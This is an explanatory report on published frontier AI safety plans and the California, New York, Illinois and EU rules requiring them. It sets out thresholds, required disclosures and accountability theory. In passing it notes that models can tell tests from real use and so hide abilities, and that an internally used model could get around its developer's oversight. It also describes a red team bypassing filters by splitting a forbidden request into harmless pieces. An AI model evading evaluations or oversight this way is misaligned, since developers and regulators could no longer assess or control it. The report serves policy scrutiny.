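# Public Disclosure of Safety Plans for Large AI Training Projects, and How It Supports Accountability

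## What is a safety plan for a large AI training project, and why make it public?

A safety plan is a developer's written account of how it will assess and reduce severe risks from the AI models it trains, which could carry out a major cyberattack, help someone build a biological weapon, or act outside the developer's control. Companies began publishing these plans voluntarily in 2023. California, New York and Illinois have since required the largest developers to publish one, under the name "frontier AI framework", and the European Union has related rules. Publication is meant to let other people hold a developer to its plan, but whether they can also depends on several other things.

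### What a training run is, and who can see into it

This report concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers called weights to turn an input into an output. Developers set these weights through a training run rather than programming the model's abilities by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, the developer refines the model on narrower material and rewards answers that people rate well or that a computer can verify.

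People usually measure the size of a training run by the number of computing operations it uses, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. The US state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Twenty thousand chips that each sustain 5 × 10^14 operations a second together perform 10^19 a second, so they would take 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, to reach the threshold.

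A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in chips, data and specialist staff. Bengio and colleagues report that costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. This matters for safety policy mainly because almost nobody outside the leading companies can afford to repeat a training run to check what a developer reports about it.

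Developers also usually limit what they reveal about their training data, and they have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Some of this secrecy protects trade secrets or security. But training data affect a model's risks. Researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, so an auditor needs to know what the developer filtered out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which informed California's present law, cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on how much they make public. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for safeguards and 15 percent for the effects of models in use.

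Developers also can't fully know what a model will be able to do before they train it, because it learns its abilities from data. They find out largely by testing it afterwards, so a plan written before the tests has to set out what they will do depending on the results.

### The parts of a plan

Most plans centre on what Bengio and colleagues call an if-then commitment. The company commits to applying safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a set level of dangerous ability. Thresholds describe abilities rather than harms so that the company can act before any harm happens. Tests establish whether a model has reached the threshold. The safeguards may be filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who may use the model, or tighter security to stop thieves copying the weights. A plan also has to state the conditions under which the company will release the model,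 hold it back or stop work on it, and name the people inside the company who are responsible for each step.

Developers differ in how much they commit to. In the versions of their safety plans that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level and to stop development at "critical", while Amazon promised not to publicly deploy a model past its threshold without appropriate safeguards.

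Suppose a company's plan compares how often novices succeed at a set laboratory-planning task when they use its model and when they have only a web search. If the company cannot rule out that the model raises their success rate by 20 percentage points or more, it commits not to release the model until filters block requests for this kind of help, an outside team has tried for 200 hours to get past the filters and failed, and the chief risk officer has approved the release in writing.

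The company recruits a hundred people with no training in biology and gives half of them the model. Of the fifty with the model, 22 complete the task, compared with 14 of the fifty without it. The difference is 16 percentage points, which is under the 20-point threshold. But with groups of this size the margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the true effect could be as large as 35. Because the company cannot rule out an effect of 20 points, the commitment applies, and its engineers install the filters. The outside team gets past them on the second day by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. The engineers close the gap, and the team starts its 200 hours again but fails to get through. The chief risk officer signs, and the company offers the model through its own servers, where the filters run. It does not let anyone download the weights, since a user who had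 them could remove the protections.

The company added filters because its threshold used the words "cannot rule out". If the threshold had depended only on the measured difference, the same trial would have led to release without filters. Real developers have faced this situation. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

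A commitment of this kind also depends on how reliable its test is. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. Test results also go out of date. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they answer, so a model that was safely under a threshold in March may be over it by September with no new pre-training. A careful plan therefore includes a rule for when to test again.

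### Transparency is not yet accountability

Publishing its plan and trial results makes the company transparent, because readers can see what it promised and some of what it did. Accountability is narrower. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European public bodies, Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum entitled to an account, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum may question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because it separates accountability from the "non-committal provision of information", even if no sanction is ever imposed.

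The forum also needs standards for judging conduct. Johan Olsen's definition of accountability, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes formulating and applying them. Together, these accounts give four conditions for accountability: a known standard, information about conduct, someone able to judge, and a consequence. The 2024 *AI Accountability Policy Report* from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, describes much the same structure for AI. In the report, information supports independent evaluation, which leads to consequences such as liability or regulation.

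Publishing a plan supplies the known standard. Before the invented company published its plan, no outsider could have called it a breach to release the model without filters, because the company had made no public commitment to use them. The standard is still an odd one, since the company being judged wrote it and could have made it looser.

Readers get only partial information about the company's conduct. If the company reports that 22 of 50 people completed the task, readers still will not know how hard the participants tried, or whether this was the company's only trial or the most favorable of three.

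Publishing a safety plan allows more people to judge it but does not assign anyone to do so. *Transparent to whom*, a 2018 article on algorithms in public and private organisations, argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. For a biology trial, that audience is small. Bommasani and colleagues nonetheless favour disclosure to the public over disclosure only to officials in many cases. They argue that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and that government resources are limited.

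Publication by itself brings no consequences beyond embarrassment and perhaps lost customers. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, and adds that the body that exposes a failing need not be the one that punishes it. For example, an audit office reports waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Similarly, a university researcher might notice that a developer had broken its plan, and a state attorney general might then seek a fine, if a legislature has provided for one.

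An older objection to the whole approach comes from Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford. *Seeing without knowing* (2016) rejects the assumption that people who can see a system will know how it works and so be able to govern it. Several of the ten limits of transparency it describes have little to do with secrecy. Exposure changes nothing when the people exposed are powerful enough to withstand it. An organisation can obscure an important fact by publishing it among many other true ones. Systems change, so even a full description covers only one moment. Engineers who build a machine-learning system often cannot explain why it behaves as it does, even with complete access to it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) restates the argument and adds evidence that too much information makes people worse at detecting a system's errors.

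Part of this does not apply to safety plans, because Ananny and Crawford were writing about attempts to look inside algorithms, and a plan describes what an organisation commits to doing. Nobody needs to understand a neural network to check whether a company ran a trial, waited 200 hours and obtained a signature. The objection is much stronger where a plan relies on test scores, because even the developer does not fully understand what produced them. Their point about power applies fully to any plan that a company can break without consequences.

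### From voluntary plans to law

For the first two years, safety plans carried no legal penalties. Several developers published plans from 2023 onwards, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety plans for their most capable models and to manage risk throughout development and use. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025. They also cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Of the four conditions, the Seoul commitments produced standards but relied on companies to meet the other three voluntarily.

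California's legislature tried a firmer approach in 2024 with SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, in part by making developers' safety practices public. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, to propose an alternative. They responded with the California Report, published on 17 June 2025.

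Its principle is "trust but verify". Developers know most about their models, so the state should rely on their expertise and have them publish what they do, while independent parties check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues also expect this to change competition, because rivals and customers who can see each company's safety measures will notice if one does less than the others.

Their main evidence for disclosure is historical. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first American warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet. Much of what the companies knew came out only through litigation, which ended in a 1998 settlement. It cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Oil companies acted similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global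 warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

These cases show the harm that concealment caused. They are weaker evidence about what published plans will achieve, because neither industry was ever required to publish them. Tobacco companies also managed to confuse the public even though independent studies linking smoking to lung cancer were public in the 1950s. Bommasani and colleagues want outside verification for this reason. They also caution that AI companies do not necessarily share the motives of tobacco companies, and concede that the effects of transparency are hard to measure. In their three success stories, which are pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, government set the requirement itself rather than asking companies to publish their own.

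Wiener took up the recommendations within weeks. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) presented his rewritten bill, SB 53, as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law and put them on a level footing. Large developers would have to write, publish and comply with a plan. The bill was much narrower than its predecessor. It set no particular standards for what a plan must achieve, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote shortly before the final votes. By then, legislators had also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and with it much of the verification. Newsom signed the bill in late September 2025 (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

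A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) gave a second reason for the law, besides accountability. Governments that regulate AI too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed. Disclosure gives legislators evidence for later rules while the technology is still changing.

New York and Illinois have also adopted laws modeled on California's, and the central duty in each is to publish a frontier AI framework. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 places safety obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in 2025 sets out how they can comply.

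## Which developers have to disclose?

Only a handful of companies have to publish a safety plan. The state laws leave out businesses that only use, host or build products on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. Among companies that train their own models, legislators have tried to pick out the biggest, measuring size by the amount of computing that goes into a model, the cost of that computing, and the developer's annual revenue. A company can be large on one measure and small on another, so who has to disclose depends on the measure chosen.

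### The thresholds in each law

In every law below, whether a developer has to disclose depends at least partly on the amount of computing used to train a model. Models trained with more computing have generally been more capable, so this amount is a rough guide to danger. Developers can calculate it before there is a finished model to test, using the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run.

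| Law | Test for the model | Test for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or a fine-tuned version of such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | None |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Over 10^25 operations | None |
| RAISE Act, New York, original (2025) | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or a distilled version costing over $5 million | Over $100 million spent in total on computing for frontier models |
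| SB 53, California (2025) | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE Act, amended (2026) | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Illinois (2026) | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm. The developer can argue that its model does not pose this risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as one that does.

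In the three state laws enacted so far, the revenue test applies only to the heavier duties. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer has to publish a short report on each model and tell the state about serious incidents. It must also publish a safety plan if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a corporation cannot avoid this duty by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales.

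Illinois copied this structure in a law that its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the duties begin only in 2028.

### What 10^26 operations costs

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data from memory and from each other, so suppose they average 40 percent of the peak. Each chip then performs about 3.96 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.42 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 70 million chip-hours. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million.

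The $2 hourly rate is an assumption, and the estimated cost is proportional to it. At $3 an hour the same run costs $210 million, and at $1 it costs $70 million. The estimate also leaves out failed experiments, staff and data, so it is well below what a company spends to produce a model.

If chips rent for less than about $1.42 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million. At that price, a model just over the computing threshold would have been exempt under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act. As prices fall, it takes more computing to reach a dollar threshold, while a threshold in operations stays fixed and becomes cheaper to cross. If the price of an operation halved every two years, a $140 million run would cost $70 million after two years and $35 million after four. Inside Global Tech explains that after 2026, a state agency could have changed SB 1047's computing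 threshold but not its dollar threshold, which would have risen with inflation.

A fixed computing threshold will reach more developers over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, with about 30 projected to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test limits the effect, because a small company that crosses the threshold has only the lighter duties.

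Better training methods cause the opposite problem. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, in four years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using only about 1.25 × 10^25. The new model would fall below the threshold, while an older, less efficiently trained model of the same ability would still be covered. A revenue test doesn't solve this, because even the richest developer owes no report on a model below the computing threshold.

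### Why New York moved to revenue

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally defined a large developer by its spending on computing, with a threshold of $100 million across all its frontier models, priced at average published cloud rates when training began. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original text, dropping the spending test and the clause on distilled models and adopting California's definitions almost word for word.

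The main stated reason for the change is consistency with California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* presents it as a way to ease compliance for companies that operate in several states, and Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that Hochul also described the amendments as aligning New York with California. Neither law firm cites evidence that revenue indicates danger better than spending does.

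Revenue does have a practical advantage, because it is already in the company's accounts. Under the original act, each developer made its own "reasonable" assessment of market prices, and a dispute over whether chips rented for $1.30 or $1.50 an hour could have decided whether a run of 10^26 operations counted.

Morrison Foerster describes the new definition as narrower, which is true for the heavier duties, but the amended law also covers some developers that the old one did not. A company whose 10^26 run cost $90 million had no duties under the original act and now has the lighter ones. Kilpatrick Townsend thought the spending test would plausibly cover fewer than ten developers worldwide. Those companies probably pass the revenue test too, so the change matters most for newcomers.

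The state laws still differ slightly in scope. New York's law exempts universities doing academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's law has neither limit.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a new company with almost no revenue spends $300 million of investors' money on computing for a single training run. At the prices above, that buys about 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have covered the company in full, and the EU AI Act does. Under the three current state laws, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it has to report on its model but does not have to publish a safety plan. If it splits the money evenly among three separate models, each uses about 7 × 10^25 operations. The state laws then do not apply, but all three models are still above the European threshold.

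The most serious gap in the revenue test is that it can exempt a company with a dangerous model but little revenue. A model's danger does not depend on whether its developer has found customers, and a company without them may be under more pressure to release quickly. California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that more legislation might then be needed.

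Distillation can keep a capable model below the computing threshold. A developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, giving it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing. SB 53 has no distillation clause, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, and nothing in its definition adds the large model's training to the small model's total. A company that has to publish a plan for its biggest model can therefore leave a distilled version out of the plan. The original RAISE Act would have covered the distilled version if it cost more than $5 million, which at the prices above is about 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

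That clause, however, would mostly have added models to the obligations of companies the act already covered, because the act applied only to developers that had spent $100 million on frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would not have been covered. In Europe, the AI Act's recitals include the generation of synthetic training data in a model's computing total, so the computation used to produce the large model's answers would count. The recitals do not mention the computation used to train the large model.

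SB 53 counts reinforcement learning on an older model toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, because its definition of a frontier model includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever succeeded. If a company trained a model last year with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning this year, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the company now has a frontier model. The original RAISE Act was less clear, since it counted only the cost of "the final training run".

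The answer changes if a second company downloads the weights and does the reinforcement learning. The resulting model may be a frontier model, because the computing total includes the original training run. But SB 53 makes a company a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing itself, and on the most natural reading the second company has not. SB 1047 would have covered it through the fine-tuning rule that Pillsbury describes, provided the original model was covered. At $2 a chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, well over that rule's $10 million minimum.

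The last case is a training run that a developer has started but not finished. SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, so a company that starts a run planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day of training. If its revenue is high enough, it needs a safety plan while the model is still in training. The original RAISE Act covered only a developer that "has trained" a frontier model, and required the plan before deployment.

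California's wording is better suited to a risk that can begin inside the company, but it depends on intent. If a company stops training at 6 × 10^25 operations because the results are poor, it appears to lose its covered status, since it has not used enough computing and no longer intends to. A company could also state a target of 9 × 10^25 and decide late in the run to continue past it. Outsiders would have trouble showing that it had planned to do so from the start.

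### Whether outsiders can tell who is covered

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature then decides. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust coverage directly, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so the final law is slower to change but leaves the decision with elected legislators. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. In August, the state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, did not yet list a report from the department.

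The department has to consider how early a developer can know the law applies to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. No measure does well on all three. A developer knows how much computing it plans to use before it begins, but outsiders have to estimate this from clues such as the size of a data centre, and they may not know that an unreleased model exists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) relied on such estimates when it reported that only a few models had passed 10^26. Revenue is easy to check for a publicly listed company and harder for a private one. Spending is the least visible, since developers rarely publish what a single run cost.

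New York requires large frontier developers to file a statement with a new state office, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can then see which companies accept that the law covers them and ask about any that are missing.

### Regulating the company or the model

The three state laws combine a model test with a company test, and proposals for the next step differ over which test to strengthen. Two bills introduced in California in December 2026 illustrate the choice. AB 1 keeps SB 53's structure but lowers the model threshold to 10^25 operations (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). This matches the European threshold, and a training run of that size would cost about $14 million at the prices above. The lower threshold would cover many smaller and distilled models, but better algorithms would erode it as they would the current one.

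SB 27's criteria focus more on the company. Its main limits are on the pace of AI research rather than on disclosure. They apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including staff costs, and has trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. Revenue is not a criterion, so a company with rich investors and no customers can qualify, although the company in the example above is too small.

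A good argument for this approach is that much of a safety plan describes the company, including who approves a release, how it protects its weights, and how it uses its models internally. These details matter just as much if the latest model used 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 11 × 10^25. The law still needs some model test, or it would also cover a bank or drug company that spends heavily on narrow AI systems, but this brings back the weakness of model tests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but warn that only research on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion. A developer could stay under that amount by doing more of its research on smaller models.

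Research spending seems a better trigger than revenue for requiring developers to publish a safety plan, because it rises before a dangerous model exists and does not depend on sales. A legislature that adopted this trigger would also have to make developers report their research spending, since outsiders could not otherwise check who had exceeded the threshold.

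## What must the published plan and the report on each model say?

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and transparency reports. The safety plan covers all of a developer's frontier models and stays on its website. Each transparency report covers one model and is published when the developer releases that model. The laws list the subjects that both documents must cover but let the developer decide what to say about each, so two companies can cover every subject and still give readers very different amounts of information they can check.

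### The ten subjects of a plan

Section 22757.12(a) of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, lists ten subjects a plan must cover. The most useful for an outside reader is how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds. A reader could learn from a full account which abilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what result meets the threshold. But a company can also set its threshold at "meaningful assistance" to an attacker and decide for itself what is meaningful.

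The plan must also cover the safeguards the company applies based on those tests. A reader could then learn which safeguard applies at each threshold, for example that a model past the biology threshold will have filters on certain requests. If the company promises only "appropriate mitigations", nobody outside can tell whether that means a filter, a line in the terms of use or something else.

The plan must also describe how the company reviews test results and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it "extensively internally". This can show whether anyone has the power to halt a release, and on what grounds. The statute does not define "extensively", so the company decides whether that includes, for example, a hundred engineers writing code with an unreleased model. The statute does not list decisions to start a training run, or to continue one after a worrying test, among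 the subjects the plan must cover.

A developer might name the outside organisations that test its models, state how long they have with each model and explain whether they may publish their findings. It could instead write that it works with external experts where appropriate, which would be true even if it hired nobody. The plan must also "incorporate" national standards, international standards and industry best practices, and developers can be just as specific or vague about these. Readers can compare the plan with a standard if the developer names the standard and lists the clauses it follows, but not if it writes only that it is "informed by leading standards".

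Developers have a better reason to be brief about the cybersecurity that protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, because a full list of defences would help a thief. But a company can safely state what kind of attacker it aims to withstand, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, and whether an outside firm has tested its defences.

The plan must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A useful description states who watches for trouble, whom they alert and how quickly. The plan must separately address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Useful details here include whether staff monitor the models that work inside the company, and whether those models may change training code or security settings without a person's approval. A statement such as "We monitor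 internal use" is too vague, because the company could be checking every action or one in a thousand.

The list also includes internal governance, the arrangements that ensure people carry out the plan. A developer can name the officer who signs off on each test and explain how employees can take concerns to the board. If it writes instead that a "cross-functional committee" oversees safety, no single person has to answer for a missed step.

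Finally, the plan must say how the company revisits it, including how the company decides that it has changed a model enough to need a new transparency report. A company that counted only new pre-training runs could improve a released model through post-training for months without reporting on it again, unless the state argued that the model was already "substantially modified" under the statute.

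The definition of catastrophic risk limits all ten subjects. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft also covered models that assist in a cyberattack. Under the enacted text, a developer's plan could omit the danger of skilled criminals using its model to help with a cyberattack, even if the damage passed $1 billion.

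### One commitment in two versions

Suppose a developer wants to cover the danger that its model could attack computer networks by itself. It might publish this commitment:

> We regularly evaluate our models for advanced cyber capabilities. Under the oversight of senior leadership, we apply appropriate safeguards before deploying any model that may pose significantly increased risk.

Or it might publish this one:

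> Before releasing a model, we will have it try to break into ten simulated company networks without human help. It will have 20 attempts at each network and 24 hours for each attempt. If it takes control of three or more networks, we will offer it only to security firms that we have vetted. The head of security will sign the result and publish it at least seven days before release. If the result is late, we will postpone the release until seven days after we publish it.

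| Question | Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| What level of ability counts as dangerous? | Whatever the company considers "significantly increased risk" | Control of three of the ten networks |
| How does the company test for it? | No answer | 20 attempts at each network, 24 hours each, no human help |
| Who is responsible? | "Senior leadership" | The head of security |
| When is the result due? | No answer | Seven days before release |
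| What happens if the model reaches the threshold? | "Appropriate safeguards" | Only vetted security firms can use it |
| What happens if the result is late? | No answer | The release moves back |

Suppose the company publishes a result on 1 June showing that the model took control of four networks, then opens the model to every paying customer on 8 June. Anyone who has read the checkable version of the commitment can see that the company broke it. Under the vague version, the company could reply that it had not judged the risk to be significantly increased, or that its terms of use were an appropriate safeguard. The checkable version also protects the company. If the model had taken control of only two networks, a critic could still call the release unwise, but not a breach.

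The number of attempts the model gets can decide the result. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of taking over a given network on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. With one attempt at each network, the chance that it takes over three or more of the ten is about 1 percent. With 20 attempts at each, its chance of taking over a given network at least once is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, and the chance that it takes over three or more is above 99 percent, even though the model and the threshold haven't changed. A company that published the threshold but not the number of attempts could later choose a number that made the result it wanted likely.

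Even with the checkable version, readers cannot tell whether the engineers gave the model good tools and instructions, or whether three networks is a sensible threshold. The simulated networks may also lack the staff who notice intruders on real ones. Readers can check whether the company kept its promise, but judging whether the promise was good enough takes expertise and usually more information.

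### How "in specific detail" became "approaches"

California's legislators considered wording much closer to the checkable version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that the July 2025 draft required a developer to describe nine subjects "in specific detail", including its testing procedures and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. The developer had to state whom it would notify of incidents and on what timeline.

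The enacted text requires a plan that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each of the ten subjects. It does not mention reproducibility or a timeline for notifying people of incidents. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed simpler disclosure requirements among the changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns".

The difference matters most for testing. A company would struggle to meet a duty to describe testing procedures in specific detail without giving the number of attempts in the example above. But it can describe how it "approaches" assessing a threshold by writing that its experts use a range of automated and manual tests. The statute does seem to require the company to reveal the threshold itself, since it refers to thresholds "used by" the developer and a plan without any would leave nothing to assess. On a very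 literal reading, though, the company would only have to describe how it sets one. Either way, the enacted wording gives a court or an attorney general much less basis for faulting a vague plan.

The final list improved on the July draft in other ways, by adding separate items on capability thresholds, which the committee had proposed that month, and on internal governance. Specific detail alone would not have made anyone safer, because a company could describe a weak test in full detail.

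The legislature could have kept "specific detail" without forcing companies to use obsolete tests or publish dangerous information. Tests go out of date quickly, so a plan might commit a company to a test that every new model already passes. The law addresses this by letting a developer change its plan if it publishes the new version with a justification. Publishing the exact test could also help a developer train its model to do well on it, or help an attacker find what it misses, but a developer may redact details for reasons such as cybersecurity and public safety.

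The looser wording also gives developers a reason to leave out detail. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own plan, so one that publishes a threshold, a test and a deadline takes on more legal risk than one that promises only appropriate safeguards. Requiring the same level of detail from every developer would reduce that difference in risk.

### The report on each model

Every frontier developer must publish the basic part of the transparency report, and large frontier developers must also publish a further part. The basic part gives the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

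Most of these would appear on an ordinary product page. Intended uses and restrictions are the most relevant to safety, since a reader could compare them with what the model does in practice. None of the seven items covers dangerous abilities, tests, safeguards, training data or the amount of computing used. The start-up from the previous section, with $300 million of computing and almost no revenue, could meet this requirement in half a page. If its own tests had found that the model could help make a biological weapon, the start-up would not have to include this finding in the report.

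In the report on each model, large frontier developers must also summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their plan, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to fulfil the plan for that model. A reader with both documents can compare what the company promised with what it reports having done.

How well that works depends on the length and honesty of the summaries. A developer that ran the biology trial from the first section could report both groups' results in a few paragraphs, with the margin of error and the instructions it gave participants. It could instead write that it assessed biological risk, that the results supported release with safeguards, that an outside organisation contributed to testing, and that it followed its framework. Those statements touch on all four summaries but contain no number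 that anyone could question. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could not claim a trial it never ran, but a short summary can be accurate and still tell readers very little.

The July draft would have required much more here too, including the results themselves rather than summaries. The developer would have had to disclose how much access outside testers had before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and what limits it had placed on their work or on what they could reveal. If releasing the model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to explain why it was releasing it anyway, how it reached that decision, and what limitations its assessments had.

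The loss of the section on outside testers is particularly unfortunate. An organisation that has a model for two days, with the safety filters on and a contract that forbids publication, can find much less than one that has six weeks and no such limits. Under the enacted law, a developer can report both as third-party involvement. The statute encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice but does not require them.

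Developers may include all this in a larger document such as a system card. They then don't have to write the same material twice, and a good system card contains far more than the law requires. But readers may have to search a long technical document for the parts that meet the four legal requirements.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's amended law has the same ten subjects, seven facts and four summaries as California's, but its wording is stronger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a plan that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" each subject. "Handles" refers to what the company does, while California's "approaches" could refer to little more than a general attitude. "In detail" also restores part of what California removed. The act does not define the phrase, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for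 Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may be able to decide how much detail is enough.

A company that operates in both states will probably publish a single plan, so New York's wording could also improve what Californians read. That wording has no legal force until the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

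The original RAISE Act required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended act's transparency and reporting sections contain no such requirement. The public would not necessarily have seen the records, but an investigator could have used them to check a published result.

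The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps California's "approaches". Its only addition to the required contents is that large developers must provide the four summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". If companies reported their results as labelled numbers, a researcher could write a program to collect them from every report and see how a test score changed from one model to the next. But the act does not set a common format or list the numbers to include, and putting a statement such as "the results supported release" in a machine-readable format does not make it easier to verify.

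In Illinois, the duty to have a plan begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act gives no separate date for transparency reports, so they appear to be due from the start of 2027. During that year, large developers would be summarising assessments made under a plan that Illinois did not yet require, although California already did.

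The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies items that the plan must contain, rather than just listing subjects for a developer to discuss. The developer must set and justify risk tiers and criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For each tier, it must describe the safeguards it would need. It must also explain who inside the company is responsible for managing the risks, and whether and how outsiders such as governments influence its decisions to go ahead with a model.

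The developer also has to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, with the assumptions behind it. For example, a company might give a 70 percent chance that one of its models will pass its next cyberattack tier between March and September 2027. Readers could use this forecast to judge whether the safeguards for that tier would be ready in time and, later, how well the company understood its own research. None of the state laws requires anything similar.

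| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required description | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten | Its processes at a high level, plus specified items, several with a justification |
| Thresholds | Those the developer uses | Same as California | Same as California | Risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk |
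| Forecast of the next tier | No | No | No | Yes |
| Report on each model | Public: seven facts, and four summaries from large developers | Same as California | Same, with machine-readable summaries | To the EU's AI Office |
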